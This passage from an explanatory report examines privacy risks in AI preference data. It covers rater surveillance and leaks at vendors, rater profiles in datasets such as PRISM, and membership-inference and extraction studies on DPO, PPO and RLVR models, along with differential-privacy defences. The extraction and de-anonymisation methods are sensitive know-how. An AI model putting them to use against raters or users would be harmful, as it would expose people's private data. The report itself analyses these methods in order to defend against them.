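Quality control also produces personal data. For Community Alignment, a public dataset of preferences from five countries, researchers at Meta hired raters through a vendor and tested them as they worked. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that about 9% of the training tasks were attention tests, in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. A rater might ask for a school science essay and see one essay, a recipe, a joke and advice on booking a cruise. Auditors also graded raters' written reasons as high, medium or low quality. The team removed more than 350 people who failed several checks.

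These checks improve the data, but they also create a record of each rater's mistakes, which can be used to decide who gets more work. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by a union and an advocacy group, includes unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and loss of access to work among its complaints. A rater's record may also count honest minority opinions as mistakes.

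Business Insider reported in June 2025 that it could open thousands of pages of Scale AI's project files because the company had left them in public Google Docs. Some contained confidential material about work for Meta, Google and xAI. Others listed contractors' private email addresses, pay details and the names of people Scale suspected of cheating. Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing from its systems. The sharing mistake in Handshake's work for OpenAI also exposed email addresses. A recorded suspicion of cheating is more damaging to a rater than an exposed address, and the rater may not know the record exists.

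Some vendors also face accusations of watching raters' screens. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria about Outlier, Scale's platform for raters. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the complaints concern tracking and biometric checks. *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (Euronews, 2026) covered the accusation the same day. Scale rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Its response suggests the dispute is more about whether Outlier is allowed to monitor raters than whether it does so. By early November regulators had not established any wrongdoing.

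In one of the lawsuits that Bindley describes, plaintiffs similarly allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients. Such monitoring could expose users as well. If the software takes a screenshot while a rater has the nurse's conversation open, it copies her message into the vendor's staff records, and later deleting the message from the chatbot company's servers won't remove that copy. There is no public evidence that the Mercor intruder obtained users' conversations this way.

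### Written reasons and files from past jobs

Raters reveal more about themselves when they explain a choice in writing than when they only select a response. In Community Alignment, they explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. One rater praised a response for recognising that children develop at their own pace. A reader might guess that this rater is a parent, though a teacher or an aunt could have written the same thing. A rater who once regretted telling an employer about an illness might mention it when explaining a preference, and the reader would not have to guess.

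In January 2026 WIRED reported that OpenAI and Handshake AI had made a much more direct request, asking contractors to upload real work from past and current jobs for use in training and testing models. The companies wanted actual documents, spreadsheets, presentations and code, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*. Contractors also had to supply the original request behind each piece, such as a manager's instructions. OpenAI told them to remove personal and proprietary information first and pointed them to a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing". OpenAI declined to comment on the report.

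The reports describe a request for files, not a leak, but the files could contain information about employers, clients and colleagues as well as the contractor. Storyboard18's *OpenAI reportedly requests contractors upload past professional work data* reports lawyers' warnings that the arrangement relies on contractors to recognise what is confidential. If the nurse's manager rates chatbots in the evenings and uploads a staffing plan, he could delete every name and still leave in the size of the night shift, the dates of someone's sick leave and his reasons for changing the rota.

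### Public datasets with rater profiles

Researchers sometimes deliberately publish raters' output with a profile of each person. The best documented example is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and had them talk to 21 language models and score the responses. A code links each person's scores to their age, gender, education, employment, marital status, religion, ethnicity, and countries of birth and residence. Participants also described their values in a few sentences. The 8,011 conversations include views on abortion and immigration, disputes at work and intimate relationships.

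Participants consented to public release, could answer "prefer not to say" to demographic questions, and had 14 days to withdraw their data. The researchers did not collect names, contact details or IP addresses. The dataset's terms forbid users to identify anyone, and the researchers promise to remove a person's entries within 30 days of verifying a request.

Software checked the 38,183 texts that participants had written and flagged 167 as possibly containing personal information. The researchers read all 167 and found none that did. But the software looked for phone numbers and email addresses, and the researchers checked only the texts it had flagged, so they would have missed indirect identifiers. The dataset also includes participants' own descriptions of their ethnicity (264 different ones) and religion (137). The rarer descriptions are indirect identifiers too. Kirk and colleagues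 acknowledge that the risk of de-anonymisation remains.

PRISM is pseudonymous, but a way to match the pseudonyms to people had evidently been kept. Two years later, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recruited 530 of the same people and, with their consent, linked their new answers to their old profiles.

Other projects protect raters differently. Zhang and colleagues told Community Alignment's 3,603 raters to leave out anything that could identify them, but also recorded their political orientation. *A View From Somewhere* (2023), a dataset of judgements about faces, replaced each worker's Amazon identifier with a random one. This stops outsiders from using the Amazon identifier to follow a worker across datasets, but the random identifier still links everything the worker did within the dataset.

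### One ranking and five hundred

Attribute inference does not require text. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) gives the example of a social media system that may infer users' politics from what they view and like. *Managing your Private and Public Data* (2014) had already started from the premise that people's ratings of television shows could reveal which US party they supported.

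A single ranking reveals very little about an unnamed rater. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) describes a method in which a language model reads one preference pair and writes a persona who would have made that choice. For a rater who put B above D, it might describe someone direct who likes practical advice. But the method can just as well produce a persona who would prefer the rejected response, so the description is plausible but isn't evidence about the rater. The rater may have put B first only because the guidelines called for it.

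Many rankings under one identifier can reveal more about a rater than a single ranking does. Suppose half the raters support party X and half support party Y. On each political prompt, one response appeals slightly more to X's supporters, who choose it 55% of the time, while Y's supporters choose it 45% of the time. An observer who knows this can guess a rater's party from whether the rater usually picks the responses X's supporters favour. The table shows how often the guess would be right, both at these rates and for a weaker tendency of 52% against 48%. The middle rows use the median number of comparisons per rater in PRISM (19) and Community Alignment (67), as counted by Zhang and colleagues.

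| Political rankings under one identifier | Correct guesses, 55% against 45% | Correct guesses, 52% against 48% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 52% |
| 19 | 67% | 57% |
| 67 | 79% | 63% |
| 500 | 99% | 81% |

The calculation overstates the observer's accuracy because it treats every choice as independent. If the 500 prompts covered only 40 issues and the rater always took the same side on an issue, the 500 choices would provide only as much information as 40 independent ones. In the stronger case, accuracy would fall from 99% to about 74%. Most raters also judge far more recipes and cover letters than political arguments, so few would make 500 useful choices.

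### Evidence from real raters

Differences in how demographic groups rate are often small. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), which analyses 25,042 politeness ratings that 506 people gave to emails, women rated the emails slightly less polite than men did. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) describes a model that learned a numerical representation of each rater from their annotations. The representations formed clusters with different demographic make-ups, which suggests that ratings contain some information about a person's background.

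Questionnaires can reveal more about raters. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) reports that raters' survey answers, without their ratings, predicted their demographics substantially better than chance, especially race and gender.

How much a choice reveals also depends on the options offered. Before building Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, who each picked a favourite among four responses to 20 everyday prompts. The researchers wrote some responses to express traditional values and others to express secular ones. They did the same for a second pair of values, physical and economic security versus self-expression. By averaging a person's choices, they could place that person on two scales that correlate with common political divides.

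Those placements are rough. Americans chose the standard AI response 61% of the time, and the main analysis left those choices out. About 14 of the 20 prompts concerned the two scales, so a typical American's position on each would be based on fewer than three choices. Ordinary rating work would usually reveal even less about values. When the researchers generated sets of four responses in the usual way, only 15% included one that expressed traditional values, so raters would seldom have the chance to choose one.

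The strongest evidence against easy profiling comes from Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They fitted a reward model in which each rater's scores combine a shared part with a personal part, and tested it on choices left out of the fitting. If people's rankings had a stable personal pattern, a model fitted to one rater should predict that rater better than a model fitted to somebody else. The advantage was 40 percentage points for artificial raters whose tastes the researchers had built in, but about zero for real raters from PRISM and Community Alignment.

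A shortage of data doesn't seem to explain this. The 37 Community Alignment raters with at least 250 comparisons showed no advantage either. When the researchers planted an artificial preference in PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Similarly, in PRISM-X, a model tuned to each person's own ratings did only marginally better than one tuned on everybody's.

Eldagla and colleagues tried to predict raters' next choices, not their party or religion, and they acknowledge that their method could miss weak preferences. Suppose one prompt in ten were political and raters chose their party's side on 52% of those. Knowing a rater's party would then improve predictions across all prompts by only 0.2 percentage points, about the size of the uncertainty in the study's result. Yet someone with a rater's choices on 500 such prompts could guess the rater's party correctly 81% of the time. Profiling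 raters from rankings alone therefore looks hard in the datasets researchers have tested, but more plausible for raters who spend months on political prompts.

### Checking whose judgement shaped a model

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM's rater profiles to show something anonymous rankings could not, that the choice of raters changes which model ranks first. One of the 21 models fell four places when they counted only US participants, and another rose seven when they counted only participants in Africa. They also simulated panels of 100 Americans, with each panel choosing one model for everybody. Compared with representative panels, all-white panels seemed to choose models that suited the US population better on average but suited non-white people worse. Outsiders can't run such a check on a commercial chatbot unless the developer publishes something about its raters. They know only from OpenAI's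 own disclosure that it picked InstructGPT's raters partly for agreeing with its researchers.

Unlike PRISM, Anthropic's public preference data from 2022 does not show which comparisons came from the same person. It holds 169,352 comparisons by 115 people, according to Zhang and colleagues, or almost 1,500 each on average, so identifiers would have created far longer records than PRISM's. Leaving them out protects the raters, but it also prevents anyone from testing whether a few prolific raters' tastes dominate the data.

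Developers can publish totals instead, such as the share of raters in each age group or country. Totals show who the raters were without attaching a profile to anyone's rankings, though they don't show whether the groups disagreed. A developer could also publish a comparison of the groups' rankings, as long as no group is so small that its results describe one or two people.

Another option is to limit how much each person contributes. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about privacy in AI assistants, limited each of its 599 raters to six samples. The purpose was variety, but the cap also keeps each person's record short. Community Alignment would have needed almost 39,000 raters under the same cap, more than ten times as many as it had. The cap also doesn't restrict what raters write, and PrivacyAlign required an explanation of at least 12 words for each judgement.

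Asking raters about themselves instead of using identifiers protects their privacy less than it seems to. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) proposes predicting people's ratings from demographic details and a survey of their online preferences, so that nobody has to link ratings to individuals. But a survey can itself reveal race and gender, as the toxicity study found. Differential privacy could instead limit what all of one rater's rankings reveal together, with some loss of accuracy. Giving raters new identifiers for each batch of tasks would be a simpler way to break up long records, but then nobody outside could tell that a single rater had supplied 249 conversations, as the busiest one in Community Alignment did.

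## What a trained model can reveal about its rating data

Even after a developer deletes the original conversations and ratings, someone with access to a model trained on them may be able to detect or extract information that remains in its weights.

### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

A model has memorised a text if it can reproduce the text, exactly or nearly, because it trained on that text. Almost any model will follow "Monday, Tuesday" with "Wednesday", whether or not it trained on a particular user's message containing those words, so this output doesn't show that it memorised the message.

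Extraction means getting a model to output text it has memorised. A model might have memorised the nurse's message even if nobody finds an input that makes the model output it.

Membership inference means working out from a trained model whether a given record was in its training data, even if the model never reproduces that record. Training on a text usually makes the model assign it a higher probability, and a tester who can measure the rise can treat it as evidence. The tester must already have the record, so a stranger can't learn the nurse's secret this way. But the result can still be revealing if the dataset has a known theme. If a model was trained only on chats from an epilepsy helpline, a positive result for a bland message would suggest that its writer had contacted the helpline. The nurse could also use such a test to check whether a company had trained on her conversation.

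Researchers usually grade membership tests by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen training record scores higher on the test than a randomly chosen record from outside the training data. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose three training records score 9, 7 and 4, and three other records score 6, 3 and 2. The training record scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. The share of correct verdicts also depends on the cut-off the tester sets and how many of the candidates are training records, so it may not be 89%.

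### Detecting preference pairs after DPO and PPO

Feng and colleagues designed a membership test for preference pairs. It compares the trained model π with a reference model π₀, usually the same model before preference training. For a prompt x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the pair's score is

π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) − π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)

Each ratio shows how much more or less probable training has made a response. In the earlier example with two answers, B's probability rose from 50% to 83% and A's fell from 50% to 17%. The ratios are 1.66 and 0.34, and the pair's score is the difference, 1.32. A pair that wasn't in the training data can also score above zero, because good training makes better answers more probable in general. The test works only if training pairs tend to score higher than other pairs.

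The researchers trained open models of up to 7 billion weights on two datasets. The first contained questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and the preferred answer was the one with more votes. The second contained film reviews, and the preferred text was the more positive one. The table gives the AUROC for Mistral-7B, one of the largest models they tested.

| Dataset and method | Preferred response alone | Rejected response alone | Whole pair |
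|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, DPO | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Stack Exchange, PPO | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Film reviews, DPO | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Film reviews, PPO | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

On Stack Exchange, a pair from the DPO training data outscored an unused pair 93% of the time. Before preference training, the figure for the same model was only 55%, so DPO accounts for most of the signal. Six other models gave similar results, with figures between 90% and 93% after DPO and no higher than 54% after PPO. A reward model rated the PPO model's responses above the DPO model's, which suggests that PPO did not produce worse answers. That comparison probably favours PPO, since PPO trains a chatbot to raise this kind of score.

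Feng and colleagues argue that this happens because DPO trains the model on the stored pairs themselves, so it can learn quirks of those responses as well as a general sense of quality, whereas PPO trains it on new responses.

The film reviews were harder to detect because the task was easy to learn. Mistral-7B could tell preferred from rejected reviews with more than 90% accuracy after a fifth of one pass through the data, and a model that has learned the general rule treats seen and unseen pairs much alike. The smallest model, a version of GPT-2, generalised less well and scored 0.77 on the same reviews. By this reasoning, a pair like B and D, whose order another rater might reverse, should be easier to detect than one where the better answer is obvious.

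The theory behind the explanation is less secure than the experiments. It leaves out the penalty for drifting from the original model, and it treats the losses on different training examples as independent, even though the same weights produce them all. Feng and colleagues also say they added a simplifying assumption in a revision to address a limitation in the original analysis.

A tester needs a reference model as well as the trained model's probabilities for particular responses, which users of a closed chatbot generally can't get. The reference needn't be exact. With a model from the same family but of a different size, the AUROC for Stack Exchange pairs was still 0.86 to 0.88. A good reference does help, though. For preferred responses alone, older membership tests scored between 0.54 and 0.60 on a DPO-trained Mistral-7B, compared with 0.80 for the new one.

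Votes and sentiment also aren't judgements by paid raters, so later researchers have tried versions of the test on data closer to real rating work. Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, trained a 2-billion-weight model with DPO on Anthropic's public preference data and got an average AUROC of 0.80. They drew the used and unused pairs from the same pool, which makes the comparison fair, but each of the three runs tested detection on at most 100 training pairs. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.74 for three models trained on annotations from OpenAssistant, a crowd-sourced project. People's judgements therefore leave a detectable trace after DPO too, though the scores reported in these tests were below 0.93.

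### Following data through the stages of RLHF

A membership test can correctly identify a text as training data even if the model would never write it out. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) looked for training examples that models reproduced, and tracked which stage of training caused the reproduction.

Researchers gave a model the beginning of a training example and compared its continuation with the original. They counted an example as memorised if the two differed by no more than about a tenth and a control model that hadn't trained on the data did not produce the same match. The control rules out code that any competent model would guess.

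The examples were about 6,500 short Python programs written by another AI. To imitate personal data, the researchers inserted invented file paths, such as a research folder under somebody's name, into about 1,500 of them. Each of the 100 different paths appeared about 15 times. The other programs tested whether the model would reproduce an ordinary line of code.

| How the developer uses the data | Ordinary code memorised | Invented personal paths reproduced |
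|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning, as with exemplar answers | 17.6% | 50% |
| Training a reward model, followed by reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference learning | 18.2% to 19.5% | 0.6% |

The reward model clearly separated the examples labelled good from those labelled bad, so a failure to learn doesn't explain the low figures for reward modelling. Almost none of the examples' text reached the chatbot through the reward model's scores. Pappu and colleagues measured what the chatbot wrote, so their result doesn't show that the reward model itself would be safe to publish.

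The results for direct preference learning need more careful reading because the researchers used IPO, a relative of DPO, and trained different base models from the one in the other two rows. Their result for ordinary code supports Feng and colleagues' warning about methods that train the chatbot on stored responses, but the result for personal paths barely does, since 0.6% is far closer to the reward modelling figure than to the fine-tuning figure.

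Prompts used only for reinforcement learning were also hard to recover. Given the first 50 tokens of such a prompt, the model completed the next 50 in less than 0.5% of cases, even after 70 passes through the data. The rate stayed below 1% when Pappu and colleagues used the much larger Gemini Pro and tried other datasets, including some in ordinary language.

Reinforcement learning does not reliably remove what a model memorised earlier. After fine-tuning, the model had memorised 319 of the ordinary examples. After reinforcement learning with other data, between 43% and 47% of the 319 remained memorised. The paper's abstract slightly overstates this as "the majority of cases", when it was slightly less than half.

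How often the model reproduced the personal paths after reinforcement learning depended heavily on the penalty for drift. The fine-tuned model reproduced them in 54.8% of its completions. After reinforcement learning, the rate was still 54.8% with the strongest penalty but 12.6% with the weakest. A penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier version also preserves what that version memorised. With a weaker penalty, however, the model memorised slightly more of the prompts used in reinforcement learning.

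### Extracting post-training data from open models

Pappu and colleagues knew the training examples and supplied the beginning of each, which an outsider usually could not do. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover post-training data without knowing any of it in advance.

The researchers used a special conversation format that developers introduce only late in training. A model that receives this format without a question tends to generate one in the style of the questions it trained on. The researchers collected a million such outputs from OLMo 2 13B, an open model with published training data, and searched its 939,000 fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each output.

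How much training data Barbero and colleagues found depended on how they defined a match. One output repeated a multiple-choice arithmetic question from the training data with the same numbers and correct answer, but changed some of the wrong options. Comparing the characters gave a similarity of 0.70, well below the usual cut-off of 0.9. Comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, gave 0.99. They estimate that character matching would have missed at least 90% of the data they could extract.

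Matching by meaning suits their main concern, that a competitor could copy a developer's valuable training data, but it measures privacy risk less well. An output with one wrong digit in the nurse's phone number might count as a match and expose nothing, while a loose paraphrase that named her ward and illness could expose her without counting as a match.

The model reproduced some examples much more closely than others. It was more likely to reproduce those that had several versions in the fine-tuning data or resembled text from earlier training. A one-off message like the nurse's should therefore be harder to extract than a stock maths problem.

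Barbero and colleagues also extracted some training questions word for word from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a maths model trained with PPO. This surprised them, because PPO rewards the model's answers and doesn't directly train it to reproduce the questions. The probability of the model producing some questions rose about a million times after training, from roughly one in 100 billion to one in 100,000. The researchers don't know what mechanism causes this.

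The finding is consistent with Pappu and colleagues' rate of under 1%, which still allows for some verbatim copies. Barbero and colleagues searched 100,000 outputs for examples and did not estimate what share of all the questions the model had memorised. Both results are evidence that PPO doesn't guarantee that prompts stay hidden.

The researchers then trained new models on the extracted material. One, fine-tuned on about 930,000 examples, nearly matched a model trained on the originals on most of eight benchmarks, but it scored 50% on following instructions, compared with the other model's 66%. The extracted text is therefore useful for training, but it may not be copied from the originals, because newly invented questions of the same kind could also make good training data.

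### Prompts with no stored answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can use prompts that have no written answer to imitate, so membership tests that measure the probability of a stored response have little to measure. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether a model's behaviour on a prompt has changed.

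The tester has the model from before this stage of training and the model from after it each answer the prompt eight times. The tester then compares how often the two versions are right and how far their token probabilities differ. A small statistical model, fitted to prompts whose status the tester already knows, combines these measurements into a score.

The researchers tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights on competition maths. The AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.84, compared with 0.50 to 0.65 for tests designed around fixed answers. It was highest on problems the model was still learning, reaching 0.94 in one case, and close to chance (0.5) on problems both versions always solved. Under GRPO, one of the study's two training methods, the model learns nothing from a problem when all its answers get the same score, so such problems leave little trace.

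Liu and colleagues also report that the test caught between 7% and 15% of training prompts when allowed only one false alarm per 1,000 unused prompts. If someone checked 100,000 prompts, of which a developer had used 100, the test would correctly flag about 15 at the higher rate and wrongly flag about 100, so only 13% of the flagged prompts would be training prompts. If half the prompts checked were training prompts, nearly every flag would be correct. The test is therefore better for confirming a well-founded suspicion than for searching a large collection.

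The method requires the model's probabilities and the earlier version of the model, and it gave mixed results with only the model's text. It also requires an objective check on each answer, so it couldn't test the nurse's question as it stands. Still, the method shows that a developer can't hide the use of a prompt simply by training on the model's own responses.

*Leaky Students* (2026) extends the point to on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's feedback on text the student wrote. Developers use a similar process to combine specialist models. The researchers kept the stored reference answers out of the student's training input but could still detect membership, in some cases from the student's text alone.

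### Recovering the order a rater chose

None of these tests isolates the ranking. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) assumes that someone already knows the prompt and both responses and wants to know only which response the rater preferred.

A correct guess doesn't by itself show a leak, because the better response may be obvious. The researchers therefore measure how much preference training improves the model's guesses on the pairs used in training, and subtract the improvement on other pairs. Suppose the original model guesses 55% of both groups correctly, and the trained model guesses 75% of the training pairs and 65% of the others. Training improved the guesses by 20 percentage points on the training pairs and 10 on the others, so the extra advantage is 10 percentage points.

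After ordinary DPO, this advantage was 9.8 points on Anthropic's preference data and 7.4 on OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. Both datasets contain judgements by paid raters, and the model had made only one pass through the preference pairs. DPO may not account for all of the gain, because the standard recipe in this study first trains the model to imitate the preferred responses, which also reveals which response the raters preferred.

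Jiang and colleagues describe their test as a sanity check and a lower bound, so a better attack might recover more. They also tested a version of DPO that adds random noise to protect the order. Its stricter setting cut the advantage to less than one point on these two datasets.

A leaked ranking harms a rater only if someone can connect it to that person. A chatbot's training text normally doesn't include raters' names, so a leak would reveal only that somebody preferred B to D. But a distinctive prompt could identify the person who made the choice when raters write the prompts themselves, as they did for Anthropic's dataset, or when users choose between two answers to their own questions.

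### The risk for each kind of data

Exemplar answers carry the clearest risk of being reproduced, because the model is trained to produce their exact words and later training stages may not erase them. InstructGPT was trained on its exemplar answers 16 times, which gave it repeated chances to learn any personal details in them. Researchers haven't measured how many of these details it memorised.

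The risk for a prompt depends on how the developer uses it. The available memorisation rates for prompts used only in reinforcement learning are low, but a low rate can still affect many people. At a rate of 0.5%, about 155 of InstructGPT's 31,000 reinforcement learning prompts would be memorised. This figure is only an illustration, because the rate comes from another model that trained on its prompts 70 times. Prompts also hold the most sensitive material in the nurse's case. Membership tests can detect some prompts that the model never repeats.

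Ranked responses are easiest to detect when the chatbot is trained on them directly, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). Using them to train a separate reward model makes them considerably harder to detect in the chatbot, though the same responses may also appear elsewhere in its training data. The chatbot usually wrote these responses, but they can repeat personal details from the prompt.

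The ordering is the least likely to identify anyone by itself, but there is evidence that it leaks after DPO. For PPO, the studies measured whether someone could detect pairs and texts, not whether they could recover the ordering alone.

None of these studies shows an outsider extracting a user's rated conversation, a rater's exemplar answer or a ranking from a large commercial chatbot. Most of the experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion weights, and the outsiders' methods generally depended on token probabilities, an earlier version of the model or control over the conversation format, all of which companies can withhold. Pappu and colleagues came closest to testing a commercial model in their work on Gemini Pro, but they worked inside Google and knew the training data.

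That gap in the evidence doesn't show that commercial models are safe. Barbero and colleagues cite earlier work on extracting training data from production models, and note that getting around a closed model's fixed format may be difficult but not impossible. Outsiders can't easily confirm a suspected leak without access to the conversations and exemplar answers the company used. A developer has its model's training data, probabilities and earlier versions, so it could run these tests and publish the rates without releasing any of the underlying text.

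## Differential privacy for rankings and what it leaves exposed

Differential privacy limits the traces of training data that membership tests can detect in a finished model. A developer adds randomness to the data or to the training and proves a limit on how much any one contribution can change the result. That limit applies to every attack on the result, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

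### The definition

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, use the standard definition. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring datasets S and S′ and any set E of possible results,

P(M(S) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(S′) ∈ E) + δ

- **M** is a procedure that involves chance, such as a training run that produces a reward model.
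- **S and S′** are datasets that are identical except for one unit, such as one rater's choice.
- **E** is any group of results someone might care about, such as all the reward models that score answer B above answer D. P(M(S) ∈ E) is the probability that the result belongs to that group.
- **ε** (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities can differ as a ratio. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.
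- **δ** (delta) is a small extra allowance for cases in which the ratio exceeds the limit.

Suppose a result has a 30% chance of occurring when the nurse's record is in the data. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0, its chance without her record must be between about 27% and 33%. If ε and δ were both 0, the data could not affect the result, so the model would learn nothing from it.

δ has to be very small because the definition permits almost anything within it. A procedure that published each record in full with a probability of one in 100,000 would satisfy the definition with ε at 0 and δ at 0.00001. On a dataset of 100,000 people, it would expose one of them on average.

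Jiang and colleagues express ε in terms of what an attacker can learn. When δ is 0, seeing the result can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε. An attacker who starts out thinking it equally likely that a rater put B or D first can become at most 73% sure after seeing the model at an ε of 1, 95% sure at 3 and 99.97% sure at 8. Most real attacks would achieve less.

Differential privacy limits only how much a model can reveal because of any single contribution. A model might learn from thousands of conversations that managers often react badly to news of an illness. Even if the nurse's conversation had never been in the data, someone could apply that pattern to her manager, and differential privacy would not prevent it.

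### The protected unit

An ε of 1 can be strong protection or almost none, depending on what the developer counts as one unit.

| Protected unit | What may differ between the two datasets | What the guarantee leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One choice | Whether the rater put B above D | The nurse's message, the answers, and any pattern across the rater's choices |
| One record | The prompt, both answers and the choice | Other records containing the same prompt or made by the same rater |
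| All of one rater's choices | Every preference that rater gave | All prompts and answers |
| All of one user's records | Everything in the data that came from the nurse | What other users wrote about her |

Researchers call protecting only the rater's choice *label differential privacy*. It needs less noise than protecting the whole text, and Jiang and colleagues defend it by arguing that prompts are often already public. Their example is the Reddit posts whose summaries OpenAI's raters compared. However, a public post can still expose someone who didn't write it.

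Cho and Sun argue for protecting the whole record when the prompts come from users. Their example is a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who has early-onset Parkinson's disease and asks about changing medication. The message contains no name, but its details could well identify the writer, and hiding which answer a rater preferred would not prevent that.

Some preference data comes from groups instead of individual comparisons. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) uses answers to the World Values Survey, which covers more than 120 societies, and adapts the differential privacy guarantee to preferences averaged over a group. It assumes that the survey's anonymity may not be enough once a model trains on signals derived from the answers.

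### Randomising one choice

Randomised response is the simplest way to protect a choice. Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for survey questions that people might be too embarrassed to answer truthfully. Applied to ratings, a program on the rater's computer sometimes reverses the choice before sending it. It keeps the true choice with probability

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

At an ε of 1, the program reports the rater's true preference with probability e/(1 + e), or about 73%, and reverses it the other 27% of the time. If the developer receives "B over D", the rater may have preferred D. A rater who preferred B is e times as likely to produce that message as one who preferred D (73% against 27%), which is the maximum ratio the definition allows.

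The developer can't trust any single choice but can still estimate the overall split. Suppose 70% of raters truly prefer B. The expected share of reported choices for B is

0.731 × 0.70 + 0.269 × 0.30 = 0.592

or about 59%. The developer knows the reversal rate and can work backwards:

true share = (reported share − 0.269) / (0.731 − 0.269) = 0.323 / 0.462 ≈ 0.70

Dividing by 0.462 also magnifies any random error in the reported share by a factor of about 2.2. The estimate has a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points with 1,000 true choices, but 6.6 points with 1,000 randomised ones. The developer would need about 5,400 randomised choices to reduce the margin to 2.8 points. The loss of precision depends heavily on ε.

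| ε | True choices kept | Choices needed to match 1,000 without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 477,000 |
| 0.5 | 62% | about 20,000 |
| 1 | 73% | about 5,400 |
| 3 | 95% | about 1,300 |
| 8 | 99.97% | about 1,000 |

For a given ε, the rater's true choice is less likely to be kept when there are more options. If a rater picks the best of the nurse's four answers, the matching rule keeps the true favourite with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 3), which is 48% at an ε of 1.

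Randomised choices also make raters harder to check. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If a program had randomised their choices at an ε of 1, the recorded agreement would have been about 55%, barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses. A vendor would find it harder to build a record of an individual's supposed mistakes, but also to notice someone clicking at random.

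### From noisy choices to a reward model

Ordinary training on data in which some choices have been reversed would produce a reward model whose score differences are too small. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, change the loss to correct for the known reversal rate. They prove a bound on the error in the reward model's weights. The bound grows with the factor (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), which is 2.2 at an ε of 1 and 20 at an ε of 0.1. Their proof assumes a reward model that scores a response by adding up its weighted features.

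Chowdhury and colleagues compare two places to add the noise. In the local version, each choice is already noisy when the developer receives it. In the central version, the developer collects the true choices and adds noise once, to the loss that training minimises. With 100 times as many choices, the extra error from privacy falls about 10-fold in the local version and 100-fold in the central one. But the central version requires raters to trust the developer and its vendor with their real opinions, and anyone who steals the stored choices gets them without noise.

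The experiments used artificial preferences, with between 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons and an ε of 0.1, 0.5 or 1. The error was lowest without privacy, higher in the central version and highest in the local one, as the theory predicts. The experiments didn't include training a chatbot, so the results don't show how much worse privacy would make a chatbot's answers.

Jiang and colleagues have since protected single choices while training much larger models with DPO. Reversing a choice changes the training step for a pair only along one direction, towards one answer and away from the other, so they add noise only along that direction. At the start of training, ordinary DPO gives each pair a push of size 0.5 towards the preferred answer. With an ε of 1, their method gives a push of size 1.08, towards the preferred answer 73% of the time and towards the other 27% of the time, so the average is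 still 0.5 towards the preferred answer. They report no notable loss of quality on models with 3 to 32 billion weights. The guarantee holds only if training uses each pair once, and a second pass would double ε.

### Fifty choices by one rater

The doubling follows from basic composition, the rule that the ε values of separate releases about the same person add up. If a rater makes 50 choices, each protected at ε = 1, the guarantee for the rater as a whole is only ε = 50. The permitted ratio is then e⁵⁰, or about 5 followed by 21 zeros, which is too large to be a practical limit.

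The noise may still help. In the earlier example of guessing a rater's party from 500 political choices, randomising every choice at an ε of 1 would cut the observer's accuracy from 99% to about 85% for the stronger tendency (55% against 45%), and from 81% to 66% for the weaker one. So an attacker won't necessarily learn everything when the total ε is very large, but the privacy guarantee is then too weak to rule it out.

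A developer could instead fix the rater's total ε at 1 and divide it among the 50 choices. Each choice would then have an ε of 0.02, and the program would keep the true answer 50.5% of the time. Chowdhury and colleagues' error factor would rise to 100. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that under this approach, more choices per person can make the reward model less accurate, even though the developer has more data.

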